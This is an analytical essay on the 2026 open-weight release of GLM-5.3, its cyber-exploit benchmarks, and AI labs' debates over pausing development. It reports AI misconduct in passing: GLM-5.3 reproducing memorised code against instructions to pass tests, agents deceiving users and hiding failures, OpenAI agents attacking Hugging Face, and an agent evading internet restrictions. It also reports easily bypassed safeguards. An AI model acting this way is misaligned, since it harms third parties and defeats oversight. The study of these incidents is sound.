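Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. Z.ai had deliberately developed the model's hacking skill by having it practise on hacking tasks during training. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*,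 Z.ai also claimed a 50% improvement over GLM-5.2 on its own coding test, which gave ordinary programmers good reason to want the model too.

The company presented the release as a gain for defenders, saying they needed "an open shield". It claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But it acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people altered or used the model.

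*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on their best exploit-building models. On August 17, while the weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. Z.ai published the weights anyway, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model.

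Z.ai's two-week delay left very little time for repairs. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took about two weeks to patch on average, counting only those that maintainers had patched. A partner that reported a flaw on the first day of the delay could therefore expect a patch at about the time Z.ai released the weights, and most users would not yet have installed it. Still, Z.ai showed more caution than its grades suggested. It had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but two months later it held back a finished model and told the public why.

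### Level with one Mythos model, behind another

In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at building exploits, while in Anthropic's results it was almost level with Mythos Preview. Both companies used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to turn the flaw into an exploit. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. Cheng and colleagues compare the last to taking control of an entire browser tab.

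Testers can report the average share of those abilities that a model reached, or count complete exploits. A model may do respectably on the average without finishing an exploit, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it a score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

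The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone gave it a way into the network. The assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

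The ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 need careful reading because Z.ai and Anthropic used different measures and compared it with different models. Z.ai reported average scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted complete exploits, of which GLM-5.3 built 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview built 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

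| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Average score | 21.4% | – | – | 57.2% | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Average score | 24% | 32% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | Average score, combining three revisions | – | – | 54.4% | – | 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits per attempt | – | – | 12% | 14% | – |

These results are compatible because by the time GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, Anthropic had already released the stronger Mythos 5. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 matters more to a bank with access to Mythos 5 than to a criminal who needs only one working exploit.

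Z.ai probably scored GLM-5.3's 54.4% more generously than CAISI scored Mythos Preview's 57.2%. According to its model card, Z.ai ran the tasks across three revisions and credited the model with any ability it reached in at least one of them. If the revisions worked like three independent attempts, a model that reached an ability half the time would get credit for it seven times out of eight.

Anthropic's counts are better evidence of near-parity because they compare the two models on the same measure. The difference of six exploits could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restrictions on Chinese developers, so an alarming result helps its political case. But the result is also awkward for Anthropic because it charges for access to its models, so it is somewhat less likely to have exaggerated.

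A 12% success rate understates what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. If every flaw were equally difficult, ten attempts at one flaw would produce at least one exploit about 73% of the time. Some flaws are much harder than others, so repeated attempts help less than this. The change since May is clearer. At that time, Mythos Preview had built complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model had built any without a proprietary set of tools around it.

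### How far the parity extends

ExploitBench covers a single piece of software, and GLM-5.3 looks weaker on broader tests. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

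Estimates of the lag also differ on whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Counting back from August, that is April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, found a longer lag, which points to January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview on exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most, but not on hacking as a whole. If so, Anthropic's forecast was wrong about exploits but may still prove right about other hacking skills.

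Japan's government was the third to confirm how quickly Z.ai's models had improved. On October 30 its AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private benchmark, and it took full control of a program's execution in four of them. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Four successes are weak evidence by themselves, but the work Anthropic's researchers did alongside the model provides stronger evidence. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

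In another test, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computation costing $20.40.

Breaking into a network often requires no new exploit, and open models came closer to the restricted ones on this kind of work. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks for a study that Wired reported on November 9. In the harder one, the model had to break into one company and then use it to reach another. GPT-6 Sol, with the access OpenAI gives vetted Daybreak users, met about 81% of the objectives overall, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The DeepSeek model matched or slightly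 beat GPT-6 Sol in some trials, but in the harder network it met 21 of the 31 objectives, while GPT-6 Sol met 27.

Price may matter more than that difference. An attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so a fixed budget could cover at least five times as many attempts with the weaker model. That helps a criminal who can attack many small companies and needs to get into only one, but it helps less against a single well-defended target, where every failed attempt may alert its defenders. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, points out that low prices also help companies test their own networks.

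Later in November, the Israeli firm A Security found that two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five commercial ones at finding flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each test site contained 14 flaws, so a single flaw separates 93% from 86%. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs.

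A Security tested models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and every model worked inside the firm's own system of four agents. Its result therefore doesn't show that open models are ahead of the best closed ones. But A Security created the sites for the test, so no model could have seen them in training, which is an advantage over tests that use real, repaired flaws. Irregular had found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers by breaking the rules. A model that does this can look better on old problems than it would on new ones.

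### Safeguards that were easy to weaken

Z.ai delayed the release partly to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards, but they were still easy to weaken. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also altered a copy of the model to refuse less and found that the copy could still do most of its normal work.

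GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that independent testers at Irregular gave it. When researchers at Epoch AI used the model to attack browsers in an isolated environment, neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model stopped them. The safeguards may have been even weaker before the two-week delay, but nobody has published a comparison.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to criminals. Whether this is true depends on what criminals could already use. Kimi K3, available a month earlier, had safeguards that didn't stop it from attempting exploits, but it couldn't complete one in the government tests. The closed models that could complete them had filters, monitoring or restricted access. GLM-5.3 was apparently the first model that could build complete exploits, rarely refused and was free to download.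 That combination adds real risk, even though the model was behind the frontier when it came out.

The Chinese models' record on accidents is better than their record on misuse. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. But there was no evidence that any of them had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. The American agents may have been more capable and had more freedom to act, so this difference is weak evidence of whose methods are safer.

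### From a published fix to a working exploit

Software developers often publish a security fix before users can install it. Anyone can read the changes to an open-source program such as Firefox as soon as they appear, and a fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap. Attackers have long known about this gap, but few had the time and expertise to build an exploit before the update arrived.

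*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Opening a web page would have been enough to let an attacker take files from a person's computer, which could include saved passwords.

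The fastest success took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI had first spent over $100,000 on preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000. But a criminal group would have to do this setup only once and might not need an environment built to research standards.

GLM-5.3's successful attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, previously unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27. Similar attacks should therefore be harder, at least until someone finds another flaw that serves the same purpose.

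GLM-5.3 never broke into Chrome, although Epoch AI spent roughly another $100,000 trying. ExploitBench tests only part of such an attack. It also gives the model a patch to study and uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it picks out the flaw for the model and stops once the model controls the engine. An attacker has to find a usable flaw among many changes and then defeat the rest of the browser's defences. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed.

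Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If fixes become public at random times during the week and go out with the next update, users wait three and a half days on average. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit would have about three days to use it, and one who needs 48 hours would have a little under two. Even careful users couldn't protect themselves during that time, because there would be no update to install. The wait can be longer, since some fixes spend time in a test version first.

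This is a problem for Glasswing and Daybreak because each flaw that their members repair in open-source code produces a public fix, so finding flaws faster gives attackers more fixes to study. Repairing a flaw is still much better than leaving it open for years, as long as the update follows quickly. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to users faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private is difficult for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally work in public.

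### The October disclosures

In the second half of October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of a "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed at the end of the month. Lambert wrote on October 30 that AI's cyber risks had "started to materialize", and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists companies call in after an attack were struggling to keep up.

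Lambert doesn't trace any of these events to GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model. The weights had been public for about two months, so the timing is consistent with a link, but it is equally consistent with other explanations. Glasswing's partners had been searching their software since April, OpenAI had widened Daybreak in August, and Z.ai was offering free scans. Each of these efforts produces disclosures when it works as intended. Cryptocurrency companies also suffered huge thefts long before AI could build exploits, so Lambert considers such thefts a poor guide to what has changed.

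A disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and told the people who could fix it. A sudden increase in disclosures could be good if defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do, or bad if attackers use the published details faster than users install the patches. Investigators can't tell which is happening from the number of disclosures alone. They would also need to know how many flaws attackers had used before the patch, and how soon after each disclosure attacks began.

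Attacks will probably remain difficult to trace to GLM-5.3, because a criminal who runs it on private hardware leaves no record with Z.ai. The lack of a confirmed attack is therefore only weak evidence that criminals aren't using the model. It is stronger evidence against very large effects, because a long failure of hospitals or electricity supplies would be hard to miss, whatever caused it.

In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. They announced this the week Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, before the model's weights were public, so its release can't explain the attack. But the attack does show that hostile groups were already willing to use AI tools that no developer could switch off.

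### What defenders gained

Companies with access to Mythos Preview found many more flaws, but how many more depends heavily on the comparison. According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, one paper compared 13 large American companies that had the model with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per company each month on a base of 29. Discoveries by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

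Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40%, which would be around 12 extra flaws a month on the same base. This comparison is probably fairer, since large Western companies have more in common with Google and JPMorganChase than most Chinese firms do. Anthropic also chose which companies got access, and may have picked ones that were ready to use it well.

The smaller figure could still understate the benefit. Independent researchers who search for flaws in return for rewards moved from the 13 companies' software to other companies' products. If some of them moved to companies in the comparison group, that group would also have disclosed more flaws, shrinking the measured difference. The paper counts only disclosed flaws, so it can't show how many attacks the extra work prevented.

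These gains came from a restricted model. There is less evidence about what GLM-5.3 did for defenders, and it comes largely from Z.ai, whose count of 2,400 flaws includes some found by its earlier models. The possible benefit is still large, because a small hospital or a security researcher in a country with no Glasswing member can download GLM-5.3 without permission. Anthropic acknowledges that the model can help people secure their systems. It is less clear how many small organisations have the staff to run such a model and deal with the flaws it finds.

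Price need not be an obstacle. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures exclude several parts of a full scan. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned task on at least 4.5% of the leads it followed, compared with under 2.5% for the others. That would matter little to an attacker, but a defender could get into trouble if the model began testing someone else's system.

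### Would an open Mythos in April have been manageable?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden change in its scale. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open model to match Mythos Preview's ability. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

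Lambert was replying to warnings that he thought had alarmed the public and the US government unnecessarily. In April, Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers with the model could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that "it would be chaos".

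On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the danger in measured terms, and he treated Mowshowitz's prediction as more reasonable than the other two. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products, though this could change.

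The months after GLM-5.3's release are an imperfect test of Lambert's original claim because by late August, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months. Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox that an attacker could have used in April, and the largest technology companies had a model at least as good as the attackers' best. If the weights had leaked on April 7, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. A fairly calm September is compatible with Lambert's view, but it is also what one would expect if Anthropic's restriction had worked.

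Other evidence supports his view. By early November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so GLM-5.3's users had plenty of unpatched software to attack. They would have had to find most of those flaws themselves, because Anthropic keeps the details private. Even so, if a good exploit-building model were enough to cause a disaster, there should have been clearer signs of one after two months with so many unpatched flaws.

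Lambert's explanation is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to build a website, bring the right people to it, and profit from the stolen files before anyone noticed. Those steps take time and labour, though they are familiar work for established criminal groups. The need for them makes a sudden catastrophe less likely, but thefts and ransomware could still increase gradually as such groups learn to use the model. One or two months is too short a period to see such an increase.

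Lambert and Wiblin disagree less than the words "fine" and "disaster" suggest. Lambert expects costly disruption, and Wiblin has since said there is an even chance that people overstated Mythos Preview's abilities. They differ over whether the damage will stay within companies that can pay for emergency repairs or spread to services everyone depends on. For Lambert, the dividing line is public infrastructure "actually going down".

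Stronger open models will make his position harder to defend if attackers' tools improve faster than repairs do. At the end of October, Epoch AI expected Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within days, and early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning fixes into exploits. A free model that could break into Chrome would threaten far more people than one that can only break into Firefox.

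## Agreements between developers, and those who stay outside them

A careful developer can hold back its own model, but it needs an agreement or a law to hold back anyone else's. Developers could agree to test to a common standard, keep certain abilities from the public, or slow down together. Each could then be careful without losing customers to the others. But a company may refuse to join or may leave once the agreement becomes expensive, and the least careful companies are probably the most likely to refuse or leave.

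### One holdout among several

Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, and each decides independently. The chance that all *n* of them keep it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three developers, 53% for six, and 39% for nine, the number of companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. For a 90% chance that all six comply, each would need to be about 98% reliable.

One unreliable member can make full compliance much less likely. If six developers each independently have a 90% chance of complying for a year, the chance that all six comply is 53%. Adding a seventh developer with a 50% chance lowers it to 27%. Longer agreements are also harder to keep. The original six would have only a 28% chance of all complying for two years, if the yearly odds stayed the same.

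Real companies don't decide independently, because one departure gives the others a reason to leave and a frightening accident might persuade them all to stay. If companies tend to stay or leave together, the chance that all six stay is between 53% and 90%.

An agreement that not every developer follows can still do some good. A holdout two years behind the leaders may not matter for a while, and the companies that keep their safeguards still protect their own users from accidents. The damage is greatest when the holdout is close to the frontier or publishes its models' weights.

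### The most optimistic developer decides

Sometimes a single developer can make a decision for everyone, even if all of them mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so it becomes public despite the others' caution.

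The curse comes from ordinary errors of judgment. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and the net harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation) in a developer's estimate. A single developer would wrongly think the release worthwhile 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 40% with three independent developers and 65% with six. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is too optimistic, even if nobody in it has become more reckless.

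Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position discuss the decision, or take into account that others who could have acted chose not to. If each of the six developers in the example released only when its estimate of the net benefit exceeded about 0.9 times the typical error, the chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16%. A release that did as much good as the harmful one did harm would still happen 99% of the time, because it also needs only one developer to go ahead.

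The release of GLM-5.3 fits the unilateralist's curse fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their best exploit-building models, while Z.ai judged that its own would help defenders and published the weights. Z.ai may have been right, since the curse doesn't show that any particular release is a mistake. But after the release, the other companies' judgment no longer affected who could get such a model.

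The theory also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and differs only in judgment. AI developers compete for customers and investors, so a company may release a model it expects to do some harm to others. Discussion that corrects honest errors won't remove this commercial motive.

### How much time a slowdown could buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing progress rather than halting it. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but today's models can teach them a great deal.

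Either way, each month of delay shortens a developer's lead over one that keeps its old pace by a month. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei later said that leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. The year or two he wants is therefore longer than most of the leads he describes.

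If the leaders slow down, followers that depend on copying them might slow down too. The table shows what happens if the leaders stop completely and one holdout carries on. In the "half pace" columns, the holdout advances at its normal speed until it catches up with the leaders, then at half speed because it has no better model to copy. The half-speed figure is invented.

| Length of pause | 4 months behind, full pace | 4 months behind, half pace | 12 months behind, full pace | 12 months behind, half pace |
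|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Still 2.6 months behind | Still 2.6 months behind | Still 10.6 months behind | Still 10.6 months behind |
| 1 year | 8 months ahead | 4 months ahead | Level | Level |
| 2 years | 20 months ahead | 10 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

A developer that stays outside a pause would slow down only after catching up, because the leaders would presumably keep selling their existing models. The follower could keep distilling from those models until its own were nearly as good. After that, it would have to rely on its own research and computing power, and Chinese companies have much less computing power than the leading American ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the frontier far by itself and thinks the United States can be more cautious than Amodei believes.

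There is only partial evidence, however, that followers depend on the leaders. Z.ai is not among the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, and several other Chinese developers do substantial research of their own. Followers would also still know during a pause that a capability is possible. A pause could delay open models that are better than today's best closed ones, but it would do little to stop followers from matching models that already exist.

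A slowdown of a few months therefore looks workable even if the Chinese companies ignore it, but a two-year slowdown would need their cooperation, or much stronger evidence that they would stall without a leader to follow.

### Promises before the summer of 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The promise did not cover careless rivals, so OpenAI would have no duty to stop competing with them.

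In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. He thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would stop too.

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on a smaller scale in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The exercise showed each company weaknesses that its own staff might have missed. But it didn't commit either company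 to fixing what the other found, and it didn't slow any developer down.

Anthropic made a more ambitious offer in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* described how the company's models were taking over more of the work of developing their successors. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

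These conditions are sensible, but together they are so demanding that Anthropic may never have to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Anthropic answers that if it paused alone, it would only change which company was in front.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask for a pause. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole field. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by August 2.

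Senior leaders signed the request, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But the signatories disagreed about what should follow, according to comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

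OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in cautious terms. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. The endorsement committed OpenAI to helping develop the tools but not to using them.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made the subject more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had affected him "viscerally" and that the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated.

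Amodei published his first essay on the subject on September 12. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

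Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse but do much less about accidents inside the companies, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that included an unreleased model.

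Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On his view, each company can decide when its own product needs more work. This is a reasonable way to handle a fault in one model, but it doesn't help a company that would delay only if its rivals did too.

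The White House accord, published on September 29, is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms, under which each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

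None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI or prevents it from publishing a model's weights. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves."

The accord is not legally enforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the document acknowledges that governments might later write its terms into law. Its value depends largely on whether either happens.

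### Pauses that no agreement required

OpenAI repeatedly paused or delayed training in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Altman told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its model training. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28.

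In another incident, on September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

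At the end of September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

These decisions show that a company may accept a costly delay even without a promise from its competitors. Such delays also avoid the legal and practical problems of a joint pause. But each followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, which the company had good commercial reasons to fix, since an agent that ignores its limits can embarrass its developer and hurt its customers. OpenAI would have less commercial reason to hold back a model that stayed within its limits but was very good at helping criminals, although it did restrict GPT-6 Cyber.

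Competitors kept releasing models after OpenAI paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI itself released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on November 5, so by then its pause clearly did not cover all new products.

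Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

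The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research that would make later models more capable, except for safety and security research. Amodei regards this as a small version of a rule that would keep AI from improving itself faster than people can study it.

Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors as a business risk in its October 26 prospectus. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on schedule in November, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news broke, although index funds were also buying that day. The rise makes it hard to argue that investors expected a serious loss. But a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

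### What the companies had carried out by December

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than other developers have. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

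Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval before publishing anything. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It called their access "deep" and said they could use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the project (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine attempts to align or control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing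 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these projects fall short of what Altman pledged. Evaluators with employee-like access could investigate anything that looked worrying, whereas a team with one assignment and a fixed end date can more easily miss problems outside that assignment. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which requires less, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the company will build on the agreements to give evaluators fuller access.

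| Commitment or proposal | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Six METR staff have broad access at Anthropic; four organisations have specific projects at OpenAI |
| Joint limits on the pace of development | Proposed by Amodei | No public agreement |
| Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Six signatories of the accord | OpenAI says its new assessments support this; the accord names no common auditor |
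| Delay before the next large training run | Anthropic alone | Moved from November to January |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic alone | A 14-day trial |
| Coordination with China | US government | A channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue |

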